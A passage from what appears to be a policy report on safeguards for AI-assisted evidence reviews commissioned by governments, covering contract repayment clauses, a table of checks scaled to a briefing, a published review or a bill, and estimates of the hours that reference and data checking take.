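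A repayment clause has to be specific because the two sides may disagree about whether a fault matters, as Deloitte and the Australian employment department did. It helps if the contract lists the faults that lead to repayment, whatever their effect on the conclusions, and requires the supplier to hand over its prompts, drafts and source files. Suppliers will probably charge more for accepting the risk, and small research teams may not bid.

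That case shows that a government can ask for its money back, but not that the risk of having to repay makes suppliers more careful. No contract clause covers a review that a policy team wrote itself. The WHO has tried to prevent faults by paying closer attention to the terms of reference for commissioned reviews and keeping in closer contact with contractors, but Porgo and colleagues do not report whether this helped.

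### What to require for a briefing, a published review and a bill

The joint statement advises reviewers to consider who will use a synthesis and how much error they could tolerate. A department can likewise ask for more safeguards when a mistake would affect more people and be harder to reverse. The last column of the table gives the basis for each step.

| Step | Internal briefing | Published review | Evidence behind a bill | Basis |
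|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the plan | Save the question and inclusion rules before the first run | Register a full protocol before the first run | The same, with the protocol sent to the legislative committee | Evidence for complete plans in economics trials; judgement for reviews |
| Record the runs | Keep the prompts and outputs | State the number of runs and publish the logs | Give the committee every run | Judgement |
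| Check the references | Confirm that every source exists | Also read the passages behind the main findings | The same, by someone outside the team | Documented failures |
| Check the figures against the source text | Those that would change the advice | All those in the main results | The same, by someone outside the team | One randomised experiment on how to check |
| Name a signatory | The official who sends it | An analyst outside the policy team | A senior analyst whom legislators can question | Judgement; mixed evidence from pilots |
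| Appraise independently | A colleague reads the question | An outside specialist in review methods reads the draft | An outside panel approves the plan and the final text | Before-and-after evidence from the WHO |
| Publish | Not required | Within 12 weeks | Before the vote, with other reviews of the same question | Judgement |
| Allow for repayment | Only if a supplier wrote it | In every outside contract | In every outside contract | Judgement |

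Even for the safeguards that have evidence behind them, the evidence comes from other settings. Neither the WHO committee nor the economics trials were set up to study how to control AI-assisted reviews in a ministry, and the reasons for expecting similar results there are plausible but not established.

An official checking an internal briefing with 20 references would need about an hour to confirm that the sources exist, at three minutes each, and another 75 minutes to read the passages behind five main claims. Checking a published review with 20 studies and 50 references would take between 17 and 27 hours: 10 to 20 to appraise the studies, nearly 5 to check the extracted data and 2.5 to confirm the references. These estimates give a commissioner a rough minimum to compare with the hours a supplier quotes for checking.

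The panel would add one or two months to a bill's timetable if it worked at the WHO committee's pace. A department with less time should keep the appraisal of the plan, because the panel can still change the question easily at that stage. The department can then publish a list of the steps it skipped.

The requirements should depend on how a department uses a review, whatever it calls the document. Otherwise officials can avoid the stricter steps by labelling everything a briefing, as some WHO departments did with their policy briefs. If a minister quotes an internal briefing in support of a bill, the briefing should go through the steps required for a bill before the vote. If the government says the matter is too urgent to wait for this, legislators can set a date on which the law lapses unless the panel has appraised the evidence by then.
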